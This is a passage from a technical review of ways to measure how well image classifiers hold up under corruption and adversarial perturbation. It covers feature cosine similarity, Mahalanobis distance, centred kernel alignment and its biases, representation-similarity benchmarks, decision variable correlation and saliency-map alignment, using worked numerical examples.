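With many features, the direction of the change can matter more than its size. For a random change to ResNet-50's 2,048 features, $|\cos\varphi|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.022. An adversarial perturbation that moved the features exactly against $w_a - w_b$ would therefore change the gap about 45 times as much as a random change of the same length. Noise and blur don't move features in random directions, so their effect usually falls between the two.

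Cosine similarity can guarantee a prediction, but the required value is different for each image. If the classifier has no biases, class $a$ stays ahead of class $b$ as long as

$$\cos(h, h') > \sqrt{1 - r^2}, \qquad r = \frac{m}{\|w_a - w_b\|\,\|h\|}$$

For the features (0.1, 1), $r$ is about 0.1 and the cosine must stay above 0.995, so 0.98 isn't enough. For (1, 0), $r$ is 1 and any positive cosine is enough. An average similarity of 0.98 is therefore reassuring for images far from a decision boundary, but not for those near one. Anyone who has the last layer's weights can compute $\Delta m$ directly from the same two feature vectors, with almost no extra computation.

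In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) show that the direction of feature changes can contain information that their size doesn't. They studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of text descriptions. They flipped and rotated each image in five ways and recorded the resulting feature changes. The five changes pointed in similar directions for adversarially attacked images but were scattered for clean ones.

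They used this agreement to detect attacks and then corrected the features along the average change. Accuracy on attacked images, averaged over 13 datasets, rose from 0.11% to 80.94%. This is higher than CLIP's 62.57% accuracy on clean images, probably because the attacker used the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contained information about the label. The result is good evidence that direction matters, but the accuracy probably overstates how well the method would work against a different attack.

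### Feature similarity in image retrieval

In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger feature changes go with more errors in image retrieval. A retrieval system converts a query image to a feature vector and returns the stored images with the most similar vectors. They altered query images with dozens of techniques, from rotation to simulated weather, and counted the returned images that belonged to the wrong category. They used OpenCLIP and Amazon Titan on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a dataset from an industrial partner.

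Across the techniques, the cosine distance between original and altered images was unrelated to the number of failures, with a rank correlation of −0.03 (p = 0.84). The Mahalanobis distance did much better, at 0.67:

$$D_M(u) = \sqrt{(u-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (u-\mu)}$$

$\mu$ is the mean of the feature vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a move in a direction where the features normally vary little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and an independent one has a standard deviation of 1, a move of 3 units counts as 0.3 along the first and 3 along the second. De Silva and colleagues attribute the better correlation to this weighting. But Mahalanobis distance is also measured from the distribution's mean rather than from the original image, and the study doesn't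 separate the two effects.

IP-Mix, which blends images while keeping their important regions, gave some of the lowest feature similarities but caused few failures. Adversarial perturbations changed the features less but caused more failures. They caused more failures in OpenCLIP than in Titan, although OpenCLIP's features stayed more similar to the originals. The attacks on the two models were not equivalent, because the researchers could compute OpenCLIP's gradients but had to approximate Titan's.

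The correlation of −0.03 is weaker evidence than it looks. The study tested each technique at only one strength, so it can't show whether similarity falls along with performance as a single alteration gets stronger. The altered condition also returned twice as many images as the unaltered baseline, which made the failure counts hard to compare, and many techniques appeared to reduce failures. The study does show that cosine distance is a poor way to rank kinds of alteration by the harm they do.

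### A shared mean inflates the cosine

Feature vectors often share a large component, which pushes every cosine similarity towards 1. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The first feature is the same for both images, so it doesn't distinguish them, but it determines almost all of the original score.

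ResNet-50's features have passed through a ReLU, so they can't be negative. The cosine similarity between two images' features therefore lies between 0 and 1, and it can be well above 0 even when the images are unrelated. For example, if every feature were an independent draw from the same exponential distribution, two unrelated vectors would have a cosine of about 0.5.

Text models have a similar problem, called anisotropy, in which the vectors crowd into a few directions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given text model.

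Centring fixes the problem of a shared mean by subtracting the mean feature vector of a large set of clean images from both the clean and the altered vectors. Subtracting a separate mean from the altered images would be a mistake here, because it would remove any shift that the corruption causes in all images, and such a shift can cause errors. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole sets of feature vectors, does centre each set separately.

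A baseline of unrelated image pairs is another remedy. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, measured the cosine distance $d = 1 - \cos$ between the clean and altered versions of an image, and compared it with the distance $b$ between a clean image and the altered version of a different, randomly chosen image:

$$\text{Inv} = \frac{b - d}{b}$$

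The score is 1 if the alteration doesn't change the direction of the features, and about 0 if an altered image is no closer to its original than to any other image. The score was plotted over ten strengths of each alteration, from none to large, and its distribution over image pairs was reported.

The raw cosine can be misleading without this baseline. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade et al., 2021) compared 1,000 ImageNet images with copies altered by the ImageNet-C corruptions, using the features of SimCLRv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. The average cosine distance was only 0.025, a similarity of about 0.975. Yet the same types of corruption halve the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 38.1%. These results come from different networks, but images that many classifiers get wrong can still have a very high raw similarity to the originals.

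### Correcting batch normalisation

A study of batch normalisation provides direct evidence that feature similarity can track accuracy. Batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks, subtracts a stored mean from each filter's response and divides the result by a stored standard deviation. The network estimates both from its training images, so they can be wrong for corrupted images.

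Suppose a filter's stored mean is 2 and its stored standard deviation is 1, but noise raises the actual mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 2. A typical normalized response to a noisy image is then 3 instead of 0. This happens for every noisy image, so the later layers receive values unlike those they were trained on.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, replaced the stored batch normalization statistics with ones computed from 32 corrupted images, without retraining any weights. With the original statistics, the cosine similarity between ResNet-50's features for clean and noisy images fell as Gaussian noise increased over five severity levels. The new statistics raised the similarity at every level. They also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, and that of a network trained with strong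 augmentation from 58.1% to 63.3%.

Changing one known cause of error therefore moved similarity and accuracy in the same direction. This is better evidence than a correlation, since the weights and the images stayed the same. But the similarity curves cover one network and one corruption, and they don't show whether the images whose features recovered were the ones the network then classified correctly. They also don't show that a classifier with higher similarity is more accurate than a different classifier with lower similarity.

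### Rescaling features changes the cosine

The cosine also depends on the scale of each feature, which the predictions may not determine. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied this in recommender systems that predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a learned user vector and a learned item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves each dot product unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two items.

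The last layer of a classifier also computes dot products, so the same argument applies. The feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 and dividing its last-layer weights by 10 changes the vectors to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98, but leaves the logits unchanged. The same kind of rescaling can change a Score-CAM map without changing any prediction. Centring the features by subtracting their means doesn't generally remove the problem, because a coordinate that was scaled up still has more influence on the cosine.

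Steck and colleagues proved that, for one common training objective, these scales are arbitrary. One choice of scales gave every item a similarity of zero to every other item. In simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, different reasonable scales gave very different patterns of similarity. A second objective, which penalises large values in the user and item vectors separately, gave unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues left open whether those were the most meaningful.

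Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because several kinds of regularisation affect the scales at each layer, but they did not test this. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in classifier training, resembles their second objective, so the scales in a trained classifier are probably not arbitrary, though they may still depend on training settings unrelated to how similar two images are.

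Bouhsine replies that cosine is reliable if training constrains the vectors to length 1, as in CLIP. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the scales have already affected their directions. The proof has a gap, since rescaling can keep every vector at length 1 in special cases. For example, rescaling can turn (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into (0.97, 0.22) and (0.97, −0.22), which changes their cosine from 0 to 0.9. This is very unlikely with many varied vectors, and the main point is sound. However, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labels doesn't meet the length-1 condition.

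*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument from rescaling to any invertible linear transformation of the features, and recommends quantities that these transformations don't affect. The change in the gap, $\Delta m$, is one of them, because the weights transform to compensate.

Vector length is another source of error, at least in text models. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that cosine underestimated how similar frequent words are in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), and attributes this to the unusually long vectors of such words. In one regression from the 2022 paper, with 1,406 observations, higher word frequency went with lower cosine but explained only about 6% of the variation. These results are about words, so they are at most a reason to check whether feature similarity depends on vector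 length in an image classifier.

### Excessive invariance

Feature similarity is high when a classifier's features are invariant, meaning that they barely change when the image is altered. But a good classifier must also respond to alterations that change the image's class. A classifier that gives every image the same features has a feature similarity of 1 under every alteration, yet it is useless because it can't tell classes apart.

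Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that accurate classifiers can also give the same output for images with different content. They built a network that turns an image into a list of numbers from which the image can be recovered exactly. It classifies using only 1,000 of these numbers, which serve as its ImageNet logits. Its error rate was 29.5%, similar to ResNet-18's 30.4%.

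The researchers then combined the logits of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first, so the network would give the same 1,000 class probabilities to pictures of different things. A gradient-based attack produced nearly the same result on ResNet-152, which can't run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to predict the labels.

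*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small adversarial perturbations were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to edits that change an image's true class but not the classifier's prediction. Training that keeps features stable may therefore raise feature similarity partly by making the classifier ignore differences that matter.

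Feature similarity should therefore be reported alongside the similarity between clean images of different classes. The formula of Bouchacourt and colleagues can combine the two if $b$ is the average cosine distance between classes.

| Classifier | Clean and altered image | Different classes | Inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features for every image | 1 | 1 | Undefined (0/0) |
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
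| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Classifier A has the higher feature similarity, but the alteration moves its features half the typical distance between classes, compared with only a quarter of that distance in classifier B. An average over all classes can still hide the fact that a classifier confuses two breeds of dog if it separates everything else, so it helps to also compare each image with the most similar other class. Even this comparison wouldn't detect the images that Jacobsen and colleagues constructed, because the network does separate the classes on ordinary photos.

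Scores can also be compared with those of an untrained copy of the network. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, in small-image experiments, invariance to rotations, shifts and similar transformations was distributed much the same way before and after training. A high score may therefore come from the architecture rather than from training. Bouchacourt and colleagues found larger differences on ImageNet, where training increased invariance to shifts and colour changes but reduced it for rotation and shear. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues designed the invariance metrics in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) to be separate from accuracy, so that a more accurate network doesn't automatically appear more invariant.

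### Comparing augmentations with corruptions

Researchers also use feature distance to measure how similar a set of training augmentations is to a set of test corruptions. They take the features from one fixed network, so the result describes the augmentations and corruptions rather than the classifier under test.

Mintun and colleagues used this kind of distance to show that augmentations help most against similar corruptions. They took the last hidden layer of a network trained with only standard augmentation, and represented each alteration $t$ by the average change it causes in the features, $f(t)$, over 100 images. The distance from a set of augmentations to a corruption is then

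$$d = \min_{a}\,\|f(a) - \bar f_c\|$$

where $\bar f_c$ is the average of $f$ over 100 random versions of the corruption, and the minimum is over 100,000 sampled augmentations.

The measure uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a few similar training images can be enough to keep the error low. In a test, networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur had low error on impulse noise until almost none of the training images contained it. As the share of impulse noise fell, the distance between the averages rose steadily, but the minimum distance stayed small, as the error did. The measure predicted error poorly for changes in brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies so much between ordinary photos.

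Modas and colleagues made a similar measurement using cosine distance. For each corrupted image, they found the closest of 100 augmented versions of the same original. The average distance from the corrupted image was 0.025 for the clean image, 0.017 for the closest AugMix version and 0.008 for the closest version made with PRIME, their own augmentation method. PRIME also gave higher accuracy than AugMix on corrupted images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 71.6% against 60.7%.

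A small distance of this kind doesn't show that the trained classifier's features stay stable. Their stability has to be measured on that classifier.

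## Comparing whole representations with centred kernel alignment

Cosine similarity compares the feature vectors of an image and its altered version, which only makes sense if both vectors come from the same network. The 500th feature of one ResNet-50 has no particular relation to the 500th feature of another that started from different random weights. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids this problem by comparing relationships between images. If two cat photos are close together and far from a truck in one set of features, CKA measures whether the same is true in the other set. The two sets can come from two networks given the same images, or from one network given clean images and then their corrupted copies.

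### The formula

Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ images and one column for each feature, and let $Y$ be the second set of features for the same images in the same order. First subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA, the most common version, is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent form is easier to interpret. Let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, so that $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the centred features of images $i$ and $j$:

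$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of image-to-image similarities, and ranges from 0 to 1. *MIPIC* (2026) gives the general version, in which another similarity function, or kernel, can replace the dot product. In this version, centring is a separate step that removes the mean from each table.

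### An example with four images

Suppose a classifier has two features and predicts "cat" when the first one is above 3, and "fox" otherwise. Two cat photos have the features (5, 2) and (5, 0), and two fox photos have (1, 2) and (1, 0), so all four predictions are correct. The mean feature vector is (3, 1), so the centred features are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first row of $K$ is 5, 3, −3, −5, and the other rows contain the same numbers in a different order.

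Now suppose blur halves the gap between the classes, so that the first feature is 4 for the cats and 2 for the foxes. The first row of $L$ is 2, 0, 0, −2. Each row adds $5\times2 + 5\times2 = 20$ to the numerator, and the sums of squares are 272 and 32:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{80}{\sqrt{272 \times 32}} = 0.86$$

The table shows this change and five others.

| Change to the clean features | CKA with the clean features | Correct predictions |
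|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to every image's first feature | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Swap the two features | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Halve both features | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Halve the gap between the classes | 0.86 | 4 of 4 |
| Move one cat from (5, 2) to (5, 20) | 0.43 | 4 of 4 |
| Multiply the second feature by 10 | 0.28 | 4 of 4 |

These hand-picked changes show that CKA can be 1 when half the predictions are wrong, and far below 1 when all of them are right, though a real corruption will often lower CKA and accuracy together.

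### The fixed last layer

*POUR* (2025) proves that multiplying all features by the same number, or rotating them, leaves their CKA with the original features at 1. This is useful for comparing separately trained networks, which may learn the same features in a different order or orientation, each with a last layer to match.

In a robustness test, however, the network classifies the corrupted images with the last layer it has already learned. That layer's weights stay fixed, so swapping the two features in the example can change the predictions. Subtracting each set's own mean can also hide a change that affects classification. If noise adds 3 to the first feature of every image, the foxes move from 1 to 4 and the network classifies them as cats, but centring removes the 3 before the comparison. Such shifts occur in practice, for example when batch normalisation applies its stored statistics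 to noisy images.

If CKA is exactly 1, the two sets of features differ only by a shift, a rotation or reflection, and an overall scale, so refitting the last layer could recover the clean predictions. In the example, raising the threshold from 3 to 6 corrects all four predictions. A CKA of 1 between clean and corrupted features is therefore evidence that the corrupted features retain the information, but not that the deployed classifier can use it.

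The shift is easy to measure separately by averaging $\Delta m$, the change in the gap between two logits, over the images. In the example, the average is 3, more than the foxes' margin of 2.

### A few images can dominate the score

Moving one cat to (5, 20) lowered CKA from 1 to 0.43, although the classifier ignores the feature that changed. An outlying image has large entries in its row and column of the table. CKA multiplies and squares these entries, so one image can outweigh all the others.

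An outlier can also raise the CKA score. With a single feature in each set, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two features. If four images have the values 1, 1, −1, −1 in one network and 1, −1, 1, −1 in the other, CKA is 0. Adding a fifth image with the value 10 in both networks raises it to 0.91.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) report in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that, in many cases, they could easily change the CKA value in trained networks without substantially changing how the models behaved. A quick check is to recompute the score without the few images farthest from the mean. If it changes a lot, the original score mostly reflected those images.

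### The largest directions hide the others

CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the features vary most. If features vary along two independent directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the CKA between them and a copy with the second direction deleted is 0.99995. CKA stays this high even if the classifier needs the second direction to tell cats from foxes.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same effect in BERT, a language model. They deleted the principal components (independent directions) of its last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. After each deletion they trained a simple classifier on what was left to predict whether a sentence was positive or negative. They considered a change detectable once a measure gave it a larger distance than it gave two BERT models trained from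 different random seeds.

CKA didn't reach this threshold until 97% of the components had been removed, when accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Orthogonal Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. This older measure is the distance that remains after rotating one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible. When the two sets differ only in their spread along each direction, it is the sum of the squared differences in spread, so smaller directions count for more than they do in CKA.

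Ding and colleagues then tested whether differences in features correlate with differences in robustness. They trained 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and measured their accuracy on 19 kinds of corruption. For each corruption, they took the most accurate network as a reference and correlated every other network's distance from it, computed on clean images, with the gap in accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes, so neither measure helped identify the less robust networks.

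The measures did better on 100 fine-tuned BERT models, with correlations of 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes. Those models' accuracy on an unusual set of sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The image classifiers varied less in robustness, which may explain part of the difference. Neither experiment compared clean with corrupted features inside one network, so they don't show whether CKA works for that comparison.

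### Too few images inflate the score

CKA is biased upwards when there are few images relative to the number of features. Suppose two networks each have $p$ features that are independent random numbers, unrelated to the other network's. Their CKA should be 0, but with $n$ images it is about

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

For 2,048 features, as in ResNet-50, the bias is 0.80 with 500 images, 0.17 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 50,000. Real features are correlated, which reduces the effective number of features and so the bias. But a CKA of 0.8 computed from a few hundred images may still be mostly bias.

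The bias comes mostly from the diagonals of $K$ and $L$. Each image's similarity to itself is positive in both tables, so the diagonals agree even if nothing else does. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Starting from the uncentred tables, with $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ as the versions with empty diagonals, it uses

$$\text{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} + \frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i\Big(\sum_j \tilde K_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_j \tilde L_{ij}\Big)\right]$$

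HSIC stands for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. Debiased CKA is $\text{HSIC}_u(K,L)$ divided by the square root of $\text{HSIC}_u(K,K) \times \text{HSIC}_u(L,L)$. For unrelated features it is close to 0 on average and can be slightly negative. It doesn't correct for outliers, dominant directions or a shift of all the features.

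Using more images also helps. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares CKA between models on ImageNet subsets with 1 to 40 images per class. Most versions of CKA stabilised at 10 images per class (10,000 in total), but a version with a narrow kernel, which counts only very similar images, needed more. A stable score can still contain some bias, so it makes sense to debias it as well.

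### Telling noise-trained networks apart in ReSi

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for 24 similarity measures, and one of its six tests concerns augmentation. For images, the researchers trained networks with Gaussian noise and kept three groups, with maximum noise variances of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Each group had five networks that differed only in their random seed. The researchers compared features from just before the last layer, on clean test images. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

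The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the similarities pick out the same-group pairs. A perfect separation scores 1. With three groups of five, 30 of the 105 pairs are same-group pairs, so a random measure would score about 0.29. The table averages the published scores over five convolutional networks (three ResNets and two VGGs).

| Measure | What it compares | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
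|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Tables of image-to-image similarities | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Distance left after the best rotation | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Aligned cosine | Each image's cosine after the best rotation | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Jaccard similarity | Overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Representation topology divergence | How points join into clusters as the distance allowed between them grows | 0.71 | 0.98 |

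All five measures did better than chance on the benchmark, which has no pass mark. Aligned cosine and Jaccard similarity were the most consistent across the two datasets. CKA's scores depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-100, it scored 1.00 for ResNet-101 but 0.45 for ResNet-18. Procrustes had looked better than CKA in the tests by Ding and colleagues, but it did worse here on both datasets. Across all the image tests combined, Jaccard similarity ranked first and CKA eighth.

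The ImageNet-100 results also include two vision transformers, although according to a figure caption, the researchers excluded them because the groups didn't separate clearly. The averages above leave them out. CKA scored only 0.37 on one of them, which may reflect the poorly separated groups more than a fault in CKA.

A high score means only that a measure can sort networks into groups, not that it can detect robustness or identify which group is more robust. The researchers used accuracy on clean images to check that the groups differed. This accuracy fell as the training noise grew, so a measure could score well by detecting that loss. The image test also left out the networks trained without noise, so it compares only networks trained with different amounts of noise.

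### Do robust classifiers resemble one another?

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022), Jones and colleagues argued that adversarially robust networks learn similar features whatever their architecture or random seed. They found that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet had high CKA with one another, while ordinary networks did not. If this held generally, similarity to a known robust network might serve as a diagnostic of robustness.

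Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard similarity and topology divergence. They compared up to seven architectures with each other at each strength of adversarial training. On the full ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness, so the original result wasn't an artefact of CKA. On ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness.

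Some networks in this study were less robust than labelled. For example, among the ImageNet networks trained with a budget of 1, DenseNet-161 classified 13.3% of attacked images correctly, while the others got 55.7% to 67.4% right. Such cases add noise to the trend but are unlikely to explain why it disappeared on two datasets.

By contrast, two networks gave the same label to fewer ordinary photos as robustness rose. Robust networks are less accurate on clean images (ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% to 62.8% at the strongest setting), so they can disagree on more of them. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich calculated the highest agreement that the accuracies allowed, and the actual agreement was well below it. Agreement did rise with robustness when measured relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values, but the researchers consider the lower limit unrealistic.

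They then checked whether the disagreement showed up in the features. For the most robust ImageNet networks, they computed similarity separately for images on which two networks agreed and images on which the networks disagreed. CKA, Procrustes and topology divergence showed more similar features on the images where the networks disagreed. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower on those images, by less than one neighbour in ten.

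This left the last layer, which the researchers replaced in each network with a new one trained on clean ImageNet images, keeping the features fixed. With the new layers, the networks' predictions agreed more often than before, in both robust and ordinary networks, except in some pairs that included a weak ResNet-18. The networks also lost some accuracy and robustness. A network and its copy with a new last layer have a CKA of exactly 1 because their features are identical, yet they differ in robustness. This is strong evidence that no measure of features alone can determine how robust a classifier is.

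A further experiment gave more support to the original idea that robust networks use more similar patterns. The researchers took a photo of one class and altered it until a network gave it nearly the same feature vector as a target photo of another class, which should add only the patterns that this network uses. They then showed the altered photo to a second network. The similarity between the two networks' features rose with robustness on all three datasets, and the agreement between their predictions also rose on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Part of the difference between robust and ordinary networks may come from the images themselves, since those made with ordinary networks looked almost the same as the starting photo, and a second network would naturally respond to them much as it does to that photo.

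### Comparing decisions instead of features

One response to these problems is to compare only the part of the features that matters for the task. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, do this for pairs of classes in four steps.

1. Reduce each network's features to 25 principal components, so that networks of different sizes are comparable.
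2. For two classes, such as cats and dogs, find the axis that best separates them in each network, using linear discriminant analysis.
3. Project every image onto that axis. The result is the decision variable, which says how strongly the image looks like one class rather than the other.
4. Correlate the two networks' decision variables over the images of each class, and average over all classes and pairs.

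Because the correlation is computed within a class, two networks don't get a high score merely for separating cats from dogs. They must also represent the same cats as more similar to dogs. The method corrects for noise in the estimates by splitting each network's units into two halves and dividing the correlation between networks by the correlation between halves of the same network. If these are 0.4 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.5.

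Qian and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks with the visual cortex of two macaques, using recordings for 3,200 images of objects in eight classes. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 ordinary ImageNet networks. More accurate networks tended to be less like the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. Nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to the monkeys, at 0.27, but they were very similar to one another, at 0.69, and much less similar to ordinary networks.

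This is consistent with the effect of fresh last layers. Decision variable correlation also fits a new linear classifier to the features, and robust networks agree more once each has a new one. The evidence is limited because there were only nine robust networks, and those with high agreement had gone through similar adversarial training, which may account for some of the similarity.

For robustness claims, the method has the weakness that it doesn't use the classifier's own last layer. The correlation also subtracts the mean of each decision variable, so, like CKA, it misses a corruption that pushes every fox towards "cat" by the same amount. Using the gap between the two logits as the decision variable, and reporting its average change along with the correlation, solves both problems. The correlation then shows whether the corruption reorders the images, and the average change shows whether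 it pushes all of them towards the wrong class.

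## Why adversarially robust classifiers often have clearer saliency maps

A proof connects the appearance of one kind of saliency map to the classifier's robustness. The connection is exact for some linear classifiers and loose for neural networks. Score-CAM produces a different kind of map, so the proof supports claims based on Score-CAM only if the result carries over to those maps.

### Gradients that resemble the object

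A gradient map is the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x z_k(x)$. Each value measures how fast the logit would change if one colour channel of one pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient map of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values. A Score-CAM map from the last layer of ResNet-50 has 49, and its weights come from masking large parts of the image.

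The gradient map of an ordinary network usually looks like noise, but in an adversarially trained network it often shows the outline and parts of the object. The two kinds of network also differ when someone repeatedly changes an image's pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network the result is a grainy version of the original image, while with an adversarially trained one it looks like an object of the chosen class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the image, so the effect isn't specific to adversarial training.

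### The linear case

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the effect with a linear classifier that has two classes. It computes the score $w \cdot x$ and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The fastest way to lower the score is to move the image directly against $w$, and a move of length $t$ lowers it by $t\|w\|$. The distance from the image to the nearest one with a different prediction is therefore

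$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|}$$

The gradient of the score is $w$ for every image. Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an image and its gradient map as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla z(x)|}{\|\nabla z(x)\|}$$

For this classifier, an image's alignment equals its distance from the decision boundary. Both are the length of the image multiplied by the absolute cosine of its angle to the gradient. An image of a given length is therefore further from the boundary the more its gradient map resembles it, and alignment is largest when the map is a scaled copy of the image or of its negative.

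The proof works only if the classifier has no bias. With a bias $b$, the distance becomes $|w \cdot x + b|/\|w\|$, but the gradient and the alignment don't change. The table shows four classifiers on the two-pixel image $x = (4, 3)$.

| Classifier | Weights | Bias | Score | Distance to the boundary | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0 | 11 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| B | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
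| C | (2, −1) | 6 | 11 | 4.92 | 2.24 |
| D | (2, 1) | −10 | 1 | 0.45 | 4.92 |

A and B fit the theory. C has the same gradient map as B but is as robust as A on this image. D has the same gradient map as A, but a perturbation of length 0.45 is enough to change its prediction.

Alignment also depends on preprocessing. Suppose preprocessing subtracts 2 from both pixels, and classifier A gets a bias of 6 to compensate. The score is still 11 and the distance is still 4.92, but the alignment falls to 2.24. Alignment values from classifiers with different preprocessing are therefore not comparable.

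### The bound for neural networks

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and its exact distance from an image is too expensive to compute. Etmann and colleagues replace it with the linearised robustness, which divides the gap between two logits by the rate at which that gap can change. With $a$ as the predicted class,

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \neq a} \frac{z_a(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_a(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|}$$

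The class with the second-highest logit doesn't always give this minimum. If the "cat" logit is 1.2 above "fox" and the gradient of that gap has length 0.5, the estimated distance is 2.4. If "cat" is also 2 above "dog" and the gradient of that gap has length 2, the estimate is 1, so the "dog" boundary is closer even though "dog" has a lower logit than "fox".

Networks with ReLUs are linear in a small region around almost every image, although the linear function differs between regions. Each logit is therefore the dot product of the image and its gradient map, plus a contribution from the network's biases. Let $b$ now be the closest rival class, $g$ the gradient of $z_a$, $d$ the gradient of the gap $z_a - z_b$, and $\beta$ the part of the gap that comes from the biases. Hats mark vectors rescaled to length 1. The bound is then

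$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \|x\|\,\|\hat d - \hat g\| + \frac{|\beta|}{\|d\|}$$

The last term is the same bias problem as in classifier C. The middle term arises because the gradient map shows only what affects the predicted class's score, while robustness depends on the gap between that score and its rival's. Fur may raise both the "cat" and "fox" scores, so it can be prominent in the cat map but matter little to the gap. If $g$ and $d$ are at right angles, the middle term is $1.41\|x\|$. Alignment can never exceed $\|x\|$, so the bound then barely constrains the relationship between alignment and robustness.

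Linearised robustness is also at least the alignment minus the two error terms, so alignment and linearised robustness must be close when both terms are small. High alignment doesn't imply high robustness when either term is large. For classifier D, the bias term is 4.47, almost as large as the alignment of 4.92. Alignment equals linearised robustness only for networks without biases, and only if one computes alignment from the gradient of the gap instead of the gradient of one logit.

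### Where the link holds in experiments

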